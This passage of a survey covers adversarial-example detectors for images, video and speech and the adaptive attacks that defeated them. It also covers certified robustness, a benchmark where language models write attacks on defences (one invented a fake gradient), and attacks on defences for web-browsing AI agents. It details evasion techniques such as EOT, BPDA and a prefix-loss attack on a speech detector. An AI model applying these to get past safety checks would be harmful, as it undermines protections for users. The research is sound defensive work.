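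None of these attacks was designed to evade the spatial check. It misses many local attacks even when the attacker does not know it exists, whether or not randomness helps against an adaptive attacker. Nakka and Salzmann's own detector, which measures how unusual the activations in the network's inner layers are, had AUCs of 87% to 100% on the same local attacks.

### Evading other consistency checks

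There seems to be no published attack designed specifically to evade the spatial check. Attackers may have paid it little attention, so the lack of such an attack does not show that the check is robust. The closest evidence comes from object detection, where a network draws boxes around objects and names them.

In *ADC* (2021), Yin, Shasha Li (not Bo Li) and colleagues attacked a detector that several of them had helped to build. The detector flags objects that do not fit their surroundings, such as a speed-limit sign at a junction where a stop sign would be normal. It summarises each object's relationships with the rest of the scene in a list of numbers, called a context profile. A small network trained on clean images then tries to reconstruct the profile, and a large error means something is out of place.

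Yin and colleagues could not backpropagate directly from this small network to the image, so they split the attack into three steps. First they altered the image until the object detector gave the wrong label. Then they worked out which changes to the context profiles would lower the reconstruction error, and finally they altered the image again to produce those profiles. In one example, the attack made the detector label a car as a television and part of the car park as a table, which made the television label less suspicious.

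The tests on PASCAL VOC photographs used a threshold that gave false alarms on 10% of clean images. An ordinary attack changed the object's label 97% of the time, but only 20% of those successes got past the check. The adaptive attack changed the label 89% of the time, and 91% of those successes got past. It worked about as well when Yin and colleagues built it on their own copy of the system, trained on different images. Success fell as the number of objects in the scene rose, probably because the attack had to keep more of them consistent. An attacker can therefore fake consistency, but the check defeated here does not draw random patches, so the question about randomness remains open.

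Attacks on segmentation have also improved. In *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation* (2024), Halmosi, Mohos and Jelasity combined new attacks with the strongest existing ones to test segmentation models that earlier work had reported to be robust. Most of the models were far more sensitive than reported, and different models were vulnerable to different attacks. The three researchers did not test the spatial check, but their results make an evaluation based on two attacks from 2017 less convincing.

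### AdvIT: consistency over time

*AdvIT* (Xiao, Deng and colleagues, 2019), which Li also co-authored, applied the same idea to video. It estimates how each pixel moved between an earlier frame and the current one, then shifts the earlier frame's pixels accordingly to make a "pseudo frame" that should resemble the current frame. It runs the network on both and flags the current frame if the outputs differ too much. This takes 0.03 to 0.4 seconds. In tests on segmentation, human pose estimation and object detection, the AUC was between 97% and 100%.

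This time the adaptive attack used EOT explicitly. AdvIT adds random noise to the estimated motion, and Xiao and colleagues averaged over 30 draws of the noise at each step of the attack. The detection rate hardly changed. But their attack alters only the current frame, so it can affect the pseudo frame only through the estimated motion. An attacker who controls the whole video could optimise several frames together, which would be a harder test.

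For object detection, attacks also became harder to detect as the allowed change grew. With one earlier frame, the AUC fell from 98% when the attacker could change pixel values by up to 2 steps out of 255 to 84% at 32 steps. Using five earlier frames raised the 84% to 95%. For segmentation, the AUC stayed at 100%.

*Defending Against Multiple and Unforeseen Adversarial Videos* (2020) pointed out that AdvIT cannot repair an attacked video. More recent video attacks do not always try to keep frames consistent. *From Pretrain to Pain* (2025) describes one that makes the network's internal features differ between neighbouring frames, because this helps the attack transfer to other models. Such videos might be easier to detect with AdvIT, since an attacker trying to evade it would want the network's outputs to stay consistent from frame to frame.

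## 2019 to 2026: the speech detector, the attacks on it and how defences are judged now

Li's speech detector cuts a recording short and checks whether the transcript of the opening stays the same, much as the spatial check crops an image and checks the labels. Yang, Li and colleagues (2018) described it in *Characterizing Audio Adversarial Examples Using Temporal Dependency*, which appeared at ICLR in 2019. They designed it to catch recordings that sound like ordinary speech to a person but that a speech-recognition network transcribes as a phrase the attacker chose, such as "hey google please cancel my medical appointment".

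DeepSpeech, the network Yang and colleagues used in most of their tests, processes a recording both forwards and backwards, so its transcript of the opening depends partly on what comes later. With ordinary speech, the opening usually contains enough information for the network to transcribe it without the rest. But an attacker tunes the added noise to the whole recording, so the researchers expected the noise to lose its effect once the end was missing.

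### Comparing two transcripts

The detector transcribes the first part of the recording alone, usually the first half. It then transcribes the whole recording and keeps only the opening of that transcript, up to the length of the other one. The score is the word error rate between the two texts:

WER = (S + D + I) / N

S, D and I are the numbers of words to substitute, delete and insert to turn one text into the other, and N is the number of words. The detector flags a recording if its score is high.

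In one of the paper's examples, the network transcribed a clean recording as "then good bye said the rats and they went home", and its first half as "then good bye said the raps". One of the six words differs, so the word error rate is 0.17. The network transcribed an adversarial recording as "this is an adversarial example", but its first half as "thes on adequate". This shares no words with "this is an", so the word error rate is 1.

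Yang and colleagues used clips of about four seconds from two collections, LibriSpeech (read audiobooks) and Mozilla's Common Voice. Against Carlini and Wagner's 2018 attack on speech recognition, the detector had an AUC of 93.0% on LibriSpeech and 93.6% on Common Voice. A small neural network they trained directly to recognise adversarial clips reached only 64.5% and 71.2%. Counting wrong characters instead of wrong words, and cutting the clips at four-fifths of their length instead of half, raised the detector's AUC on LibriSpeech to 96.9%. The detector also flagged every song in another team's set of songs with hidden voice commands, but Yang and colleagues did not report how often it would flag ordinary songs. They left out one-second voice commands because a single word is too short for the comparison.

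They did not give detection rates at a low false alarm rate, although Carlini and Wagner had recommended this in 2017. This matters for speech because networks also make mistakes on clean recordings. DeepSpeech had a word error rate of 27.5% on clean Common Voice recordings. When it transcribes a recording badly, its transcript of the opening alone may well not match the opening of its full transcript, which could cause a false alarm.

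### The authors' own attacks

Yang and colleagues cited the obfuscated-gradients paper and followed its approach when they tested another type of defence, which alters a recording before transcribing it. One version rounds each sound sample to a multiple of 256, which should remove faint noise. Their adaptive attack added noise in multiples of the same step, so the rounding left it in place. They also attacked versions that smooth the recording or halve its sampling rate. Across the three versions, 90% to 100% of the attacks succeeded, on 50 recordings from each collection. But the attack on rounding needed much louder noise. On LibriSpeech, the noise's peak rose by 25 decibels, to about 18 times the amplitude, which put it outside the range they described as tolerable to listeners.

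They tried three adaptive attacks on their own detector. The segment attack changed only the first part of the recording and succeeded on 2% of recordings. In one failed case, the transcript began with the attacker's phrase and ended in fragments of the original sentence. The concatenation attack altered the two parts separately and joined them. In one example, the separate parts were transcribed as "this is an" and "adversarial example", but the joined recording was transcribed as "this is a quantity of people and set to work in a lift".

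Yang and colleagues took these failures as evidence of how much temporal dependency matters in speech. They are weak evidence about the detector, because the attacks mostly failed to produce the target phrase. The concatenation attack optimised each part without accounting for how the other would affect it, so it is unsurprising that the joined recording was transcribed differently.

The combination attack was more serious. It optimised the whole recording and its opening together:

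minimise ‖δ‖² + c · ( ℓ(x + δ, t) + ℓ((x + δ)ₖ, tₖ) )

Here δ is the added noise, x the clean recording and t the target phrase. The subscript k marks the opening part, and ℓ measures how far the network's output is from the desired text. When attacker and detector both cut at the halfway point, the AUC fell to 60.7%. Yang and colleagues then had the detector cut at a random point between 20% and 80% of the way through, and the AUC rose to 88.9%. The table gives their results for attackers who prepared for more cuts.

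| Cuts the attacker prepared for | AUC, detector cuts at 1/2 | AUC, detector cuts at random |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 60.7% | 88.9% |
| 1/2, 2/3 | 63.3% | 80.1% |
| 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 | 66.5% | 78.5% |
| 1/2, 2/3, 3/4, 4/5 | 70.1% | 74.2% |
| 1/2, 2/3, 3/4, 4/5, 5/6 | 73.6% | 73.4% |
| Chosen at random | 88.0% | 87.3% |

The random cut's AUC fell with every cut the attacker added, from 88.9% to 73.4%, yet Yang and colleagues concluded that it appeared robust in all cases. All five of those cuts were at the halfway point or later, while half of the detector's random range lies before that point. An attacker who spread the cuts more evenly would probably have done better.

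Yang and colleagues did not say whether the attacker in the last row averaged over random cuts, as EOT requires. If the attacker had drawn a new cut at every step, the attack should have done at least about as well against the random detector as the attack with five fixed cuts. It did much worse, and roughly matched an attack prepared for a single cut. That would make sense if the attacker drew one cut per recording and kept it. In that case, the test did not show that randomness protects the detector.

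### An attack without a target phrase

Abdullah, Rahman and colleagues at the University of Florida (2019) tested the detector with a very different attack in *Hear "No Evil", See "Kenansville"*. They wanted to help dissidents evade automated surveillance of phone calls. Their attack splits a recording into its component frequencies and removes the faintest ones, which people hardly miss but speech-recognition systems rely on. The title refers to a system that transcribed "no evil" as "Kenansville" under the attack. The attacker needs no knowledge of the system but cannot choose which wrong words it produces. In a study, 61 people listened to a partly altered phone conversation, and only 11% of their transcriptions contained errors.

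Abdullah and colleagues tested the detector by running 266 altered and 534 clean recordings through Google's speech service. Like Yang and colleagues, they compared the transcript of each recording's first half with the transcript of the whole. The AUC was 52.7%, barely better than guessing. They had left out altered recordings for which the service returned no text, about a fifth of those they made. Including these recordings would have lowered the AUC further, because two empty transcripts match perfectly.

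The attacker in this test did not know about the detector. The detector probably failed because removing faint frequencies damages every part of a recording in the same way, so the network makes similar mistakes with or without the second half. Yang and colleagues had claimed success only against the attacks they tested, and on speech-to-text systems all of those attacks aimed to produce a chosen phrase. How much the failure matters depends on what the attacker wants. Giving a voice assistant a false command requires particular words, but an attacker hiding from a keyword search only needs the transcript to be wrong.

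### The 2020 attack on thirteen defences

In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) attacked thirteen published defences and got around all of them, some completely and others partly. The speech detector was the only one of the thirteen that did not deal with image classification. Tramèr and colleagues attacked the version with the random cut, which they considered the hardest to attack.

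Tramèr and colleagues would have tried almost exactly the same combination attack as Yang and colleagues. They were confident that Yang's attack contained an error, because it sometimes failed even with no limit on the noise. The adaptive test of the LID detector had shown the same warning sign.

Their own attack used this loss:

L(x′) = ℓ( f(x′), t ) + ℓ( f(x′ₚᵣₑ), tₚᵣₑ )

Here f(x′) is the transcript of the altered recording, f(x′ₚᵣₑ) is the transcript of its opening, and tₚᵣₑ is the start of the target phrase, trimmed to the current length of f(x′ₚᵣₑ). Suppose the target is "this is an adversarial example" and the network produces nine characters from the opening. The attack pushes those nine characters towards "this is a". If the network produces fifteen characters at a later step, the attack pushes them towards "this is an adve". The detector only checks that the two transcripts agree,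 so the attacker does not have to control how much of the phrase falls in the opening.

Tramèr and colleagues described the way they calculated this prefix as their most important change. They took it from the target phrase instead of the network's current transcript of the whole recording, because early in the attack that transcript is still wrong and would pull the opening in the wrong direction. They applied the loss to cuts at 25%, 50% and 75% at once, and found that the resulting recordings also fooled the detector at cuts in between, so they did not need to average over many random cuts.

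The attack produced the target phrase and fooled the detector 100% of the time. The median change to the most-altered sound sample in each recording was 46 on a scale of 65,536 steps, compared with 41 without the detector, so evading the detector made the noise only about 12% larger. This comparison is more informative than the success rate, because an attack with no limit on the noise should always succeed.

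Tramèr and colleagues could not establish exactly why the original test had failed, because Yang and colleagues had not released their attack code. They first suspected the single constant that weights both parts of the loss, but their own attack worked without separate weights. They also suspected the code of Carlini and Wagner's audio attack, which tightens the limit on the noise by 10% after each success and is hard to debug. Tramèr and colleagues' version tightened the limit only after the attack had fooled both the network and the detector. Before publishing, they contacted the teams behind all thirteen defences. Twelve confirmed the results, and one, which the paper does not name, did not reply.

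### Why better testing had not been enough

Tramèr and colleagues found that testing had improved greatly. Almost no defence papers included an adaptive attack in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. But researchers often reused an attack that had beaten an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one. In other cases the attack's loss was a poor measure of success, so even a perfect optimiser could have missed adversarial examples.

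One of the thirteen, *The Odds are Odd*, is a detector that works much like Li's consistency checks. It adds random noise to an image and flags the image if the classifier's logits change too much. The paper's own evaluation had used EOT, but ordinary attacks tend to produce images that are either more or less sensitive to noise than clean ones. Tramèr and colleagues instead picked a clean image of another class and altered the input until its logits matched that image's. This reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 17%, and adding EOT reduced it to zero.

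They also considered it a warning sign if an adaptive attack did no better than an oblivious one, as had often happened in the test of the spatial check.

They concluded that randomness, such as the speech detector's random cut, rarely helps a defence that was not designed around it. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (2023) makes a related case in its title. For example, if a recording gets past the detector on one random cut in five, an attacker who submits it ten times has an 89% chance of getting through at least once.

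### From detection to guarantees

Li later worked on certified robustness, a mathematical guarantee that no change to an input within a stated size can alter a model's output. She, Linyi Li and Tao Xie surveyed the field in *SoK: Certified Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, first posted in 2020. The survey contrasts certified methods with empirical defences, which new adaptive attacks can usually break. All three of her detectors are empirical defences.

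Randomised smoothing, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter analysed in 2019, shows how a guarantee can work. The system makes many copies of an image, adds different random noise to each, classifies them all and returns the most common answer. If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, and the most common answer has probability p above one half, then no change to the image smaller than

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

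in Euclidean size can alter the result. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative function. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.9, R is about 0.32, nearly twice the mean change of 0.169 that Carlini and Wagner needed to fool an undefended CIFAR-10 network. The guarantee holds because moving the image a short distance barely changes the set of noisy copies, so the vote can shift only a little. In practice the system has to estimate p from a limited number of copies, which leaves a small, known chance of error.

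Unlike the random cut, this randomness is part of a proof, and the proof covers even attacks that nobody has invented yet. But the proof does not cover changes larger than R or guarantee that the original answer was right.

### Can language models do the attacking?

Tramèr and colleagues insisted that people had to design adaptive attacks by hand for each defence. Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) used *AutoAdvExBench* to test how far language models could do this alone. The model gets a defence's code and must write a program that alters 1,000 images within a set limit. The attack counts as successful if the defence's accuracy drops below half its accuracy on clean images.

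To build the benchmark, Carlini and colleagues narrowed more than 600,000 papers to 211 that described varied defences and had public code. They got the code from only 46 of those papers to run. The rest failed mostly because of outdated software and missing instructions. The 46 papers yielded 51 implementations, and the team added 24 simplified ones from a course on attacking defences. All of these defences protect image classifiers, so the benchmark does not include the speech detector.

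In the March 2025 version, the best model on real research code, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, broke 11 of the 51 defences. It got 31 to run in the required form and obtained gradients for 22, but a single gradient step produced adversarial examples for only 13. Obfuscated gradients were one obstacle. When the gradient existed but pointed in a useless direction, the model never found the right fix. In one case, it replaced a step that had no derivative with an invented gradient that added up the pixels.

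In the final version, from July, Claude Opus 4 broke 30% of the real defences, and a combination of agents broke 37% of them and 87% of the simplified ones. These are the newest published scores, but the models are now well over a year old, so the scores probably understate what current models can do.

### Evaluation in 2025 and 2026

Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argued that evaluating defences is becoming harder as research moves from image classifiers to language models. With images, researchers could agree on what counted as a wrong answer, limit the change to each pixel, and use gradients to search for the worst case. Even that problem remains largely unsolved after a decade. When a defence is meant to stop a language model from producing harmful text, there is no exact definition of success and no natural limit on the input, and people still find stronger attacks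 than automated searches do. Companies also update their models without notice, so researchers may be unable to repeat a test on the same system.

Rando and colleagues also discuss the opposing argument that small pixel changes were always a simplified stand-in for real security, and that the new problems may look harder because researchers have stopped simplifying them. They reply that researchers who cannot solve a well-defined problem have little hope of solving a vague one, and recommend more work on narrow problems that can be measured exactly. They also note that some newer defences look for signs of misbehaviour in a language model's internal activations, although similar detectors for adversarial images eventually failed.

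For images, *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes a continuing cycle in which researchers propose defences and adaptive attacks break them. Adversarial training still holds up in tests, but it is difficult to apply to large models, lowers accuracy on clean images, and does not protect against kinds of change left out of training. According to the paper, no current defence combines provable guarantees with practical robustness at the scale of deployed systems that handle both text and images.

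Recent tests still use the techniques of 2018. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) examined defences for AI agents that view web pages as images. Against an attacker who did not know the defence, agents protected by JPEG compression were 40.0% accurate and those protected by random noise were 39.6% accurate. Accuracy fell to 8.3% when the attacker used BPDA to get past the compression, and to 12.1% when the attacker averaged gradients over two draws of the noise at each step.
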